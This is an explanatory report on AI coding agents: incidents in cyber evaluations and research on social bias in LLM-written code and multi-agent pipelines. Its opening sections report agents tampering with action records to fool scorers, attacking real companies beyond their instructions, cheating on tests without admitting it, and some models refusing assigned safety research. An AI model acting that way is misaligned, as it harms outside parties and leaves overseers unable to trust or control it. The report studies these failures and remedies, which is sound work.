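Even an agent's attempt to hide its actions is ambiguous. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% tampered with it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. All of this evidence also depends on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out important information. In separate work, AISI found that models that cheated in evaluations often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning.

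Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as people intend. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the set-up instead of its product, but its description is reasonable for the research model that stopped. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

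Many of the agents seem to have knowingly broken rules to complete a task. This doesn't reduce the harm to victims, but it affects which remedies are likely to work. If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional, clearer instructions should help, and Anthropic thinks they probably would have prevented its incidents. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had clear instructions about how to do their task and put enormous effort into getting around them.

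Misconfigured tests explain part of the behaviour, but similar problems occur in ordinary work. A BMI calculator's tests may contradict its requirements, or the Engineer may lack a permission it needs. An agent that responds to an impossible task by attacking whatever blocks it is therefore dangerous in real projects too.

### What the testers and developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously, examine its partners' systems more strictly and train its models further on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 showed. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

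OpenAI now plans safeguards both against people who misuse a model and against a model that takes unauthorised action. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated to find out how training produced them.

A later AISI test suggests why limits on internet access matter. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted entry point. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Another setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the internet was off, so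 the models had no open route to real companies.

That test shows that an unrequested attack by a current model could go further than one by Sol. It didn't measure how often agents attack unasked, because these agents were told to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits of the test, including that the network had no security staff and the models' safeguards were off.

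### From hacking tests to ordinary software work

The rates in these evaluations are a poor estimate of how often a coding team would behave this way. An Engineer agent that builds a BMI calculator hasn't been told to break into anything, and it usually runs on a released model with its safeguards on. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. In its report on the July incident, AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

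Studies of coding work have produced less alarming results, though they still show problems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research at all, which is inconvenient but visible. These models are older than the ones in the 2026 incidents.

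OpenAI tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks drawn from its own staff's work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This test is closer to a software company's situation than any hacking test, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. The result is also relative, so a customer can't tell from it how often to expect trouble.

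For most software teams, agents cheating on their tasks is a more immediate concern than a break-in. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, as did coding agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Cyber classifiers are of little use against this, because deleting a test doesn't look like hacking. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so an orchestrator that relies on agents' own reports may pass the work on as finished.

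## How a model's social bias becomes program logic

An agent can also do harm while following its instructions and breaking no rule, because the model it runs on can write discrimination into an ordinary program. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that judges whether someone is suitable to be a journalist. The prompt listed the person's university major, communication skills, gender, religion and other characteristics, and asked the model to write a condition based on the necessary ones. The model's code accepted people who had studied journalism unless they were transgender.

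The prompt contained no request for that exclusion. A tester who tried the function on a male and a female journalism graduate would get the right answer both times.

### A test that changes one attribute

Rabbi and colleagues define social bias in code as an unjustified difference in output caused by a protected attribute. Let $f$ be the program, $np$ the person's other attributes and $p_i$ one protected attribute, such as gender. The program is biased on $p_i$ if changing it to another value $p_i'$ changes the result while everything else stays the same:

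$f(np, \dots, p_i, \dots) \neq f(np, \dots, p_i', \dots)$

Their testing tool, Solar, applies this definition. It creates several people who differ only in gender, runs the function on each of them and checks that the answers match. It then does the same for religion, age and the other protected attributes. The journalist function fails because it returns yes for a woman and a man with journalism degrees but no for a transgender person with the same degree.

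With this method, called metamorphic testing, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the answers should agree. But a function that rejects everybody passes the test, so Rabbi and colleagues also measure whether the code uses the attributes the task needs and leaves out the sensitive ones. The journalist function does badly on this measure too, because it ignores communication skills.

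The Code Bias Score is the percentage of executable programs that show bias. If $N_e$ programs run and $N_b$ of them are biased, then

$\text{CBS} = \dfrac{N_b}{N_e} \times 100$

If a model writes 100 programs, 90 of them run, and 36 of those treat people differently because of at least one protected attribute, the score is 36/90, or 40%.

The Bias Leaning Score measures which group the biased programs single out. For a group $i$,

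$\text{BLS}_i = \dfrac{N_{i\_bias}}{N_{bias}}$

where $N_{bias}$ is the number of biased programs and $N_{i\_bias}$ counts the prejudiced references to that group. The gap between the highest and lowest scores within one attribute shows how one-sided the model is. If 12 of 20 programs with a gender bias single out men and only two single out women, the scores are 0.6 and 0.1, and the gap is at least 0.5.

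Rabbi and colleagues interpret a high leaning score as a preference for the group, but their definition doesn't quite support this, because the journalist function mentions transgender people only to exclude them.

### The first measurements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the Code Bias Score in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*. They showed models two finished functions, one about cars and one about apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as a function to find "disgusting people" by ethnicity. Codex, the OpenAI model behind the coding assistant Copilot at the time, completed the third function with biased code in 82.64% of cases.

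That figure is weak evidence about ordinary programming. If a function has to pick out disgusting people and its only inputs are the people and their ethnicity, the model can hardly complete it sensibly without naming an ethnic group. The labelling rule counted naming any real group as bias, and Codex scored about as high with flattering adjectives such as "stylish" as with insults.

Liu and colleagues also found more bias in larger models, with bias scores rising from 9% for the smallest CodeGen model to 63% for the largest. But they counted meaningless completions as acceptable, so the smallest model may have looked fair because it often failed to write a sensible condition.

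Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that sabotaged agents, used more realistic requests in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*. Their 334 tasks, such as assessing whether a candidate is qualified for a job, concerned income, employment and health insurance. The prompt listed the available attributes, including protected ones, and allowed the model to use any of them.

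The tool reads each program to find its inputs and the values it compares them with, then runs the program on combinations of those values. With three ages and two genders, it makes six comparisons for age bias and three for gender bias. People checked the programs that wouldn't run.

GPT-4-turbo's code showed age bias in 52% of cases. When the model attempted each task five times, at least one program showed age bias for 84% of the tasks, and all five did for 18% of them. One unbiased program is therefore weak evidence that the model's next one will be unbiased.

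### Asking for fair code and testing for it

Huang and colleagues next tried to remove the bias. They wrote five prompts that named the protected attributes and told the model to avoid bias. Some added examples of fair code, and others asked the model to think step by step. They then repeated the experiment, this time also giving the model a report of which tests its earlier code had failed. The table shows the percentage of programs with any bias.

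| Model | Original code | Best prompt alone | Worst prompt alone | Best prompt with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.05 | 27.54 | 60.78 | 0.30 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 60.78 | 28.44 | 59.88 | 7.49 |
| GPT-4 | 59.88 | 32.34 | 68.56 | 4.79 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.51 | 35.33 | 64.97 | 10.18 |
| PaLM-2 CodeChat | 17.96 | 23.05 | 33.83 | 3.89 |

The best prompts roughly halved the bias of three models, but every prompt increased PaLM-2's bias. The prompt with the most examples made GPT-4 more biased. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the longer text mentioned the sensitive attributes more often.

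Test results helped every model, probably because models are bad at finding this kind of bias in their own code. When shown its own programs with an age bias, GPT-3.5 detected the bias in only 19% of them. A failed test identifies the attribute causing the problem.

The drop to 4.79% for GPT-4 probably overstates how fair the code became. The same testing method supplied the feedback and scored the result, so the model could fix what the tests examined and leave the rest. For example, none of the tests used an age above 65, so they missed rules that applied only to older people. A check of PaLM-2's code found that the tests had missed 12 of 153 biased cases. Adding more test values caught them all but increased the testing time from about one minute to 66 minutes.

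The repairs could also change what a program did. In a manual check of ten programs before and after repair, three no longer did the same job. A hiring function that stopped using age but also stopped reading work experience would be no use to an employer.

### 343 tasks and four older models

SocialBias-Bench, the benchmark that Rabbi and colleagues built for Solar, contains 343 tasks about social benefits, university admissions and awards, employee development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. The researchers wrote the first tasks by hand, had GPT-4o generate more, and then checked and corrected them. The task descriptions are neutral, and the protected attributes appear among the person's details, not as inputs to the function.

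Four models wrote five programs for each task. The table gives the Code Bias Score overall and for each of the seven protected attributes.

| Model | Overall | Age | Gender | Religion | Race | Employment status | Marital status | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.6 | 31.3 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 17.6 | 34.6 |
| codechat-bison | 40.1 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
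| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 17.8 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 13.9 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores don't describe current models. The scores also depend heavily on the tasks. A version of Google's codechat-bison scored 18% in Huang and colleagues' experiments and 40% here.

The journalist task suggests one way a benchmark can raise bias scores. It lists only two majors, journalism and communication, and two levels of communication skill, high and very high. All of these would suit a journalist, so the relevant attributes give the model little to select on, while gender and religion come with full lists of groups. If many tasks look like this, the benchmark may push models towards conditions based on demographics.

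The models leaned towards different groups. On race, GPT-3.5 leaned towards Black people, codechat-bison towards white people, CodeLlama towards Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku towards Hispanic and Asian people. A model's overall score is a poor indicator of how one-sided it is. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest score for race but the widest gap between racial groups, 0.89 out of a possible 1, though that gap was calculated from only about 70 programs.

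Rabbi and colleagues attribute these differences to each model's training. That is plausible, since all four models received the same tasks, but the study didn't examine any training data.

### When a request for fairness backfires

Rabbi and colleagues tried two instructions to reduce the bias. One told the model to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness. The other added that the model was a fair and impartial developer.

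| Model | No instruction | Step by step | Step by step with fair persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.58 | 72.65 | 68.66 |
| codechat-bison | 40.06 | 55.51 | 49.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33 | 36.65 (doubtful) | 48.78 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34 | 25.72 | 25.13 |

The persona increased bias in three of the four models. In CodeLlama, bias fell by a small but statistically significant amount. CodeLlama's code also became slightly better at using the right attributes, although according to the paper's text, this measure fell for every model.

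The step-by-step result for Claude 3 Haiku should not count as evidence. All eight of its bias scores are identical to those in the paper's temperature experiment, which did not use the step-by-step instruction. Its score for using the right attributes is identical to GPT-3.5's. Somebody probably copied the wrong numbers into the table. Without that row, the step-by-step instruction clearly increased bias in two models and made no significant overall difference in one.

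Rabbi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out the model's stereotypes, but this is a guess because they didn't analyse the reasoning itself. A vague request for fairness, with no instruction to leave out gender or religion, might also make the model pay more attention to them. The model might then try to be fair by adding a rule about a group.

Huang and colleagues used more specific prompts in their experiments. The most detailed one told the model to identify attributes that might cause bias and avoid using them. It reduced bias in four of the five models, all except PaLM-2. In a role profile, an instruction to ignore age and gender is therefore more likely to work than an instruction to be fair, though neither replaces testing.

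### Is the bias fixed in the weights?

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that social bias is part of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and that no prompt can reliably overcome it. Their temperature experiment is a good test of that claim.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance there is in the model's choice of each next word or symbol. The model gives every candidate $k$ a score $z_k$, and the temperature $T$ determines how the scores become probabilities:

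$P(k) = \dfrac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

Lowering the temperature doesn't change a model's weights, but it makes the model pick its most likely option more often. Suppose a model has to choose between a condition on skills and a condition on age, and picks skills 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it picks skills 88% of the time. If it had preferred age by the same margin, the lower temperature would have raised the share of biased code from 60% to 88%.

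Both patterns appear in the overall bias scores:

| Model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.6 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| codechat-bison | 40.1 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 38.6 |

CodeLlama's bias score more than doubled as the temperature fell, while codechat-bison's halved. CodeLlama was the least biased of the four models at a temperature of 1 and the second most biased at 0.2, so a company that compares them at a temperature it doesn't use could choose the wrong one. One model's biases can also move in opposite directions, as when GPT-3.5's gender score fell from 21% to 15% while its overall score rose.

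The table has some errors or unexplained differences in counting. At 0.4, codechat-bison scores 27% for age but 22% overall, which is impossible if both figures cover the same programs, because every program biased on age should also count toward the overall figure. The trends for CodeLlama and codechat-bison are too large and steady for one or two wrong cells to explain.

The weights contain the model's biased tendencies, including CodeLlama's apparent tendency to make a demographic condition the most likely choice, but they don't alone determine how much bias reaches the code. A setting outside the weights can more than double that amount, and so could some of the prompts. Retraining may still be the most thorough remedy, but these experiments didn't test it.

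### What reasoning does in newer models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, found that reasoning usually reduced bias, lowering the share of biased programs from 64% to 40% on average. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including four reasoning models from 2025 that can work through a problem before they answer. They told the standard models to think step by step, without mentioning fairness.

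Their tasks come from *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. Each prompt contains an example function that adds or subtracts points for each of a candidate's attributes, followed by a request for a similar function and a list that mixes protected attributes with ordinary ones such as grades. This encourages the model to give points for everything on the list, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

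Reasoning looks less effective in the results for individual models than in the average of 40%. Bias fell by 20 percentage points or more in only four models, and the quality of their code also fell sharply. The quality score, from 0 to 1, comes from PyLint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style.

| Model | Biased programs without → with reasoning | Code quality without → with reasoning |
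|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 80% → 18% | 0.80 → 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78% → 21% | 0.47 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% → 7% | 0.83 → 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 56% → 36% | 0.73 → 0.55 |
| Average of the other five | 61% → 56% | 0.73 → 0.78 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that these models focused more on fairness and less on the code. The models may also have written fewer working decision rules. The study's bias rate covers all generated programs, whereas Solar's covers only those that run, and a program without a scoring rule can't give anyone extra points. Some of the apparent fairness may therefore reflect poor coding ability, as some of the apparent safety did in the malware tests. Among the models that still wrote good code, reasoning had little effect on bias, though it increased it slightly in Qwen3-8B.

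Letting Llama 3.1 8B reason for longer reduced its bias from 56% to 35%, but also lowered its code quality from 0.63 to 0.46. Qwen3-8B hardly changed. Raising the temperature also reduced Llama's bias and code quality, and barely affected Qwen.

A model can also reason fairly and still write biased code. One model had to evaluate applicants to a training programme for computer teachers. It reasoned that it should be careful not to disadvantage certain groups, but its code gave an extra point to anyone who was male or from a minority, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have approved the code.

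Sun and colleagues also tested two of Huang and colleagues' fairness prompts on five of the nine models. Both worked much better than the vaguer instructions had on the older models. They reduced the average share of biased programs from 56% to about 20%, and bias fell in every model. The prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking cut Qwen3-14B's bias from 59% to 10% with no loss of quality. These results are good evidence against the claim that instructions can't overcome the bias, though neither team compared the vague and specific wordings on the same models.

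### Rewriting the reasoning

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, ProbeDebias, intervenes between the reasoning and the code. A detector adds a fixed sentence to the model's reasoning which states that the reasoning is biased. It then measures how surprising the model finds that sentence. If the sentence $q$ has $m$ tokens (pieces of words) and $x$ is the reasoning inside a short analysis prompt, the average surprise is

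$\ell = -\dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(q_t \mid x, q_{<t})$

A sentence about bias should follow naturally from biased reasoning, so a low $\ell$ suggests bias. The researchers trained a small add-on to the model to increase the difference in $\ell$ between biased and unbiased reasoning. When the detector flags the reasoning, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, shortens it and removes the biased steps. The original model then writes the code from the revised reasoning.

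This reduced the share of biased programs from 56% to 9% with almost no loss of quality. Much of this reduction may come from shortening the reasoning. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Coder, shortening the reasoning without mentioning bias reduced the rate from 58% to 30%. Removing only the bias reduced it to 27%, and doing both reduced it to 9%.

The method barely worked on unfamiliar tasks. On 32 tasks from the team that built Solar, including some that involved housing decisions and attributes such as religion, it reduced the share of biased programs only from 60.0% to 54.4%. Sun and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the method transfers, but a company with its own kinds of tasks shouldn't expect a rate close to 9%.

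Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, also found that bias persisted in code from GPT-4o and Gemini after four attempts to reduce it, including examples, step-by-step reasoning and a group of agents. Their standard for bias is more lenient. They run each function on a whole dataset of people, change one protected attribute, and count the function as biased only if the decision changes for at least 10% of the people. They acknowledge that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the right threshold.

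None of these measurements covers the leading models of late 2026. They suggest that a new model may write biased code, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Bias in the tests a model writes

A model can also put stereotypes into test cases. Du and colleagues asked models to invent people who would score highly on functions that measure traits or health risks. For a person at high risk of HIV, the models frequently chose a Black man. Such a test doesn't discriminate against anyone by itself, but programmers often treat test cases as examples of what the software should do.

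Du and colleagues' scores show that nine of the eleven models were more biased when writing tests than when writing functions, although they report that all eleven were. The exceptions, Mistral 7B and CodeGemma 7B, were more biased when writing functions. In the functions, they found less bias on gender and race than on less-studied characteristics. Most models favoured college applicants whose parents had high incomes or doctorates.

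### What the tests miss

A program can discriminate without using a protected attribute. Suppose a hiring function rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. It gives the same answer when Solar changes the applicant's gender, so it passes the test, but it would still reject many women who stopped work to raise children. The gap is a proxy, an attribute that stands in for a protected one because the two are related.

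Rabbi et al. and Sun et al. both acknowledge that their methods don't detect proxies. This also limits the evidence for their remedies, because a model that has to stop using age could use graduation year instead, and its bias score would improve. Detecting such a proxy requires data on real applicants, or at least knowledge of how the attributes are related.

A test that changes one attribute at a time can miss bias against a combination of attributes. Suppose a function rejects only Black women. If the test starts with a white man, it tries a Black man and a white woman, and the function accepts both. The test finds the bias only if it starts with someone closer to the affected group, such as a white woman, and then changes her race.

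Testing every combination would solve this. If a Black woman and an otherwise identical white man get different answers, changing her race and then her gender must change the answer at one of the two steps. But the number of combinations grows quickly. The five races, five genders and five religions in SocialBias-Bench already give 125 versions of each person. Even if every combination were tested, separate scores for race and gender wouldn't reveal that the rule affected only Black women.

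The hardest problem is that some programs have a good reason to use a protected attribute. Doctors interpret a child's BMI using charts for the child's age and sex, so a BMI calculator for children has to use both. A test that required the same answer for a boy and a girl would reject a correct program.

Benchmarks handle this by deciding for each task which attributes are legitimate to use. Du and colleagues treat age as a protected attribute in hiring but as an ordinary one in medical treatment. Rabbi and colleagues allow age for licences and education for occupations. Other choices are more debatable. Huang and colleagues counted age, education and occupation as protected, though their tasks included estimating an insurance fee and setting a salary. They found no false positives from their automated tests in the programs they checked by hand, but this shows only that the output changed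 with the attribute, not that the change was unfair.

A difference in treatment may be an attempt to make things fairer. In the medical tasks, Du and colleagues found that most models gave priority to women and Black patients. A hospital might consider this discrimination, or it might want to correct for worse access to care in the past. The test flags the code either way, and the model shouldn't make that decision without telling anyone.

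## What dividing the work among agents does to social bias

In a team, one agent can decide which personal attributes a program may use before another writes the code, and a reviewer can check the code afterwards. But agents can also persuade each other to adopt a stereotype. On Rabbi and colleagues' 343 benchmark tasks, a team that worked in a fixed sequence wrote biased programs less often than a lone developer agent did. A team that started with a group discussion was not clearly better than the lone developer.

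All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, and each team attempted each task only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

### Two teams and a lone developer

Rabbi and colleagues used FlowGen, a system that gives agents the roles and procedures of a human software team. Its Waterfall version has four agents: a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. They work in a fixed order, much as in MetaGPT, and the tester reports failures to the developer. In the Scrum version, all the agents first discuss the task. A fifth agent, the Scrum Master, then turns the discussion into a list of tasks.

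The researchers also removed roles from the Waterfall team. In other runs, they added one sentence to the agents' role profiles: "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias." The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published bias scores and the share of programs that ran.

| Team | Programs that ran | Biased programs | Code Bias Score | Ran with no bias found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
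| Waterfall, all roles | 294 | 72 | 24.49% | 222 |
| Scrum, all roles | 316 | 99 | 31.33% | 217 |
| Developer alone | 331 | 119 | 35.95% | 212 |
| Waterfall, fairness sentence in every profile | 293 | 91 | 31.06% | 202 |
| Waterfall without tester | 255 | 53 | 20.78% | 202 |
| Waterfall without architect and tester | 254 | 84 | 33.07% | 170 |
| Waterfall without requirements engineer and tester | 211 | 78 | 36.97% | 133 |

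The Waterfall team's bias score is about a third lower than the lone developer's. But fewer of its programs ran, so it delivered only ten more programs that ran and showed no bias. The 49 programs that failed to run don't account for the lower score, because even if they had been biased as often as the lone developer's, the team's score would have been only about 26%.

### Which roles make the difference?

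Rabbi and colleagues credit the roles at the start of the sequence with limiting bias. If the requirements engineer for the journalist function writes that the decision depends on university major and communication skills, it has fixed the relevant attributes before the developer starts. The architect's design repeats them, so the developer has less reason to add a condition about gender. The Scrum team replaces this strict handover with a shared discussion, and the researchers suspect that agents reinforce each other's assumptions during it.

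The runs with missing roles partly support this explanation. Without a tester, a team with both early roles, the requirements engineer and the architect, scored 20.78%. Removing the architect as well raised the score to 33.07%, and removing the requirements engineer instead raised it to 36.97%. Both increases are too large to attribute to chance. But a requirements engineer and a developer did hardly better than a developer alone. Both early roles were needed to lower the score, so the results don't support Rabbi and colleagues' view that requirements engineering is the main safeguard.

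In one summary, the researchers attribute the 36.97% to removing the requirements engineer alone, but they had removed the tester too. The figure also excludes the 132 programs from that team that didn't run. Across all 343 tasks, the team produced 78 biased programs, or 23%, compared with 21% for the full team. Removing the requirements engineer may have increased the number of programs that didn't run more than the number that were biased.

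Removing only the tester lowered the score from 24.49% to 20.78%. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the tester introduces bias through logic written to suit its tests. But a gap of that size would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the drop may be random.

### Did the fairness instruction really backfire?

With the fairness sentence in every profile, the score rose from 24.49% to 31.06%. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that making every agent responsible for fairness is worse than making none of them responsible. A two-proportion test estimates how easily luck could produce such a gap. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of biased programs, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of programs, and $p$ the share in both groups together, then

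$z = \dfrac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$

Here $p_1 = 72/294 \approx 0.245$, $p_2 = 91/293 \approx 0.311$ and $p = 163/587 \approx 0.278$. The gap is 0.066 and the denominator is 0.037, so $z$ is about 1.8. If the sentence made no difference, about 8% of such experiments would still show a gap at least this large in either direction. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

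The same calculation comparing the Waterfall team with the lone developer, which wrote 119 biased programs out of 331, gives a $z$ of about 3.1. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that the Waterfall team writes fewer biased programs than a lone developer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the fairness sentence does harm. The evidence for the Scrum team's advantage over the lone developer is weaker than either, since a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

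The test treats the two sets of programs as independent, although both teams worked on the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive and might lower the 8%, but it requires the outcome of each task, and the paper gives only totals.

Even if the harm is real, spreading responsibility too thinly is a poor explanation for it. If that were the cause, giving the sentence to a single agent should have helped, but the score was 30.54% when only the developer had it and 30.93% when only the tester did. It was 25.42% for the product manager, apparently another name for the requirements engineer, and 25.00% for the architect. The sentence looks harmless at the start of the sequence and possibly harmful close to the code. However, all five runs share one baseline, so a lucky run by the team without the sentence would make all five look worse than they are.

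### The wrong baseline makes teamwork look better

Rabbi and colleagues also compare the Waterfall team's score with the 60.58% that GPT-3.5 scored without FlowGen. The lone developer's 35.95% is a fairer baseline, because that agent ran inside FlowGen at the same temperature as the team and differed mainly in working alone.

Temperature explains almost none of the gap between the two baselines, since GPT-3.5 without FlowGen scored 60.29% at the team's temperature setting. About 25 points of the 36-percentage-point drop from 60.58% to 24.49% occurred before a second agent was added. FlowGen's role profiles, which list each agent's work in numbered steps, may be responsible, but no experiment isolated their effect.

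### Less bias on employment, more on religion

The effect of teamwork also depends on the attribute. These numbers of biased programs are again calculated from the percentages, and a program can count towards several attributes.

| Attribute | Developer alone (331 programs) | Waterfall (294) | Scrum (316) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 69 | 36 | 55 |
| Education | 67 | 40 | 62 |
| Gender | 22 | 13 | 32 |
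| Age | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Marital status | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Race | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Religion | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The Waterfall team's lower overall score comes mostly from employment status and education. The team wrote more programs that discriminated by race or religion than the lone developer did, though the numbers are small. The Scrum team wrote 20 programs with a religious bias, compared with the lone developer's three. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, even considering that it is one of the most striking in the table.

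A company might reasonably prefer the lone developer's mix of errors, because an employer can often defend a rule about education but rarely one about religion.

### The Fairness Monitor Agent, step by step

Rabbi and colleagues' own remedy gives the choice of attributes to an agent that has no other job. Despite its name, the Fairness Monitor Agent consists of three agents added to an ordinary pipeline:

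1. Classify. An ordinary requirements agent writes a requirements document from the task description. The first fairness agent then sorts every attribute into required or restricted and adds the list to the document. Anything the task doesn't explicitly call for is restricted.
2. Generate. The developer writes the code from this document and gets no other instruction about fairness.
3. Review. An ordinary reviewer looks for functional faults, and an ordinary repair agent fixes them. The second fairness agent then compares the code with the list. It reports any condition that uses a restricted attribute and any required attribute that the code leaves out, but it doesn't edit anything.
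4. Repair. The third fairness agent rewrites the whole function to remove the reported faults. The new version goes back to the ordinary reviewer, in case the repair has broken something.

Review and repair continue for up to three rounds and stop early when the fairness reviewer finds no faults.

The default in the first step is strict because the program may seem to work perfectly even if the classifier wrongly allows an attribute such as religion. If the classifier instead wrongly restricts an attribute such as income, the program will work badly and a later agent may notice.

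| Stage | Any bias | Age | Education | Employment status | Uses the right attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's code | 48.40% | 27.99% | 18.08% | 22.16% | 75.80% |
| After round 1 | 27.99% | 13.99% | 9.91% | 18.08% | 79.30% |
| After round 2 | 21.87% | 9.91% | 4.08% | 16.91% | 81.63% |
| After round 3 | 16.91% | 3.50% | 0.87% | 16.62% | 83.97% |

The code used the right attributes more often as it became less biased, because the repair agent also added required attributes that the developer had left out.

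The agents never saw the results of the bias tests. An earlier method from the same research group used such results and reduced bias by up to 65%, about as much as this one. The newer method could therefore suit a company that has a task description but no fairness tests.

The bias scores fit counts out of 343, so every program seems to have run, unless the researchers divided by the number of tasks regardless. If they all ran, 285 working programs showed no bias, compared with 222 for the Waterfall team, which would be a stronger result than the lower bias score. A Waterfall team without a tester scored 20.78%, and chance could explain why that differs from 16.91%.

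### Is employment status always irrelevant?

After the third round, 58 programs were still biased. Of these, 57 treated people differently because of employment status, while other kinds of bias had almost disappeared.

Rabbi and colleagues attribute the reviewer's failure to catch the bias to its knowledge of the world. Employment and income go together in real life, so when code uses both, the reviewer tends to accept a condition on employment as justified. The same association led the developer to write the condition. This is an example of correlated errors, in which one agent misses another's mistake because it would have made the same one.

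But the reviewer may sometimes be right. A function that determines who can get unemployment benefit has to check whether the applicant has a job. Rabbi and colleagues' benchmark lists "employee status" among the relevant attributes for its 51 social-benefit tasks. The paper doesn't define the term, which might mean something narrower than employment status, such as full-time or part-time work. A model could easily confuse the two, and so might a careful human programmer.

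The results aren't broken down by task type, so they don't show how many of the 57 programs came from the social-benefit tasks. At least six came from other tasks, even if every social-benefit task produced one. Reading the 57 programs would show how much of the remaining "bias" is a reasonable use of the attribute. Until someone does, 16.91% is best treated as an upper limit on the unjustified bias these tests can detect.

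### 65% less than what?

Rabbi and colleagues describe the fall from 48.40% to 16.91% as a 65.1% reduction compared with a developer agent alone. They also explain that the starting score was already below 60.58% because the classifying agent had prevented many violations. These descriptions conflict because a developer agent that has received a list of restricted attributes isn't working alone.

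If the starting score includes the classification, the 65.1% measures only the effect of review and repair. That would weaken the researchers' argument that preventing bias early works better than repairing it late, because nearly half the programs would still have been biased after the developer received the list, and repair would then have removed almost two-thirds of those cases. FlowGen's lone developer scored 35.95% without any list. Measured from that score, the reduction is 53%, though the comparison is rough because the two developers had different prompts.

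Running the same developer with and without the list would show what the classification contributes. The experiment would take few resources, since it needs no review or repair.

### Do agents talk each other into stereotypes?

Most research on this question comes from outside software. Yang-Smith and colleagues searched in November 2025 for work on fairness in multi-agent systems. They found 350 papers and kept 18, of which ten were peer-reviewed. Few of the 18 examined tools for developers, and everyday work such as code review and debugging received little attention. Seven papers studied gender, more than any other attribute.

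The reviewers included studies of other settings if similar interactions could occur in a software team. They warn that these studies identify risks that might carry over to software but don't measure effects on code. The review was quick and one person did most of the screening, so it probably missed some papers. It also came too early to include Rabbi and colleagues' team experiments.

In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, one of the 18 papers, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) gave groups of agents male or female names and asked them to divide up work, such as fixing the computers in a school lab and looking after its sign-in sheet. Each agent proposed an assignment, the group discussed the proposals for two rounds, and each agent then gave a final answer. The bias score is the share of assignments that followed gender stereotypes minus the share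 that reversed them.

| Model | One model, no group | Group, before discussion | Group, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
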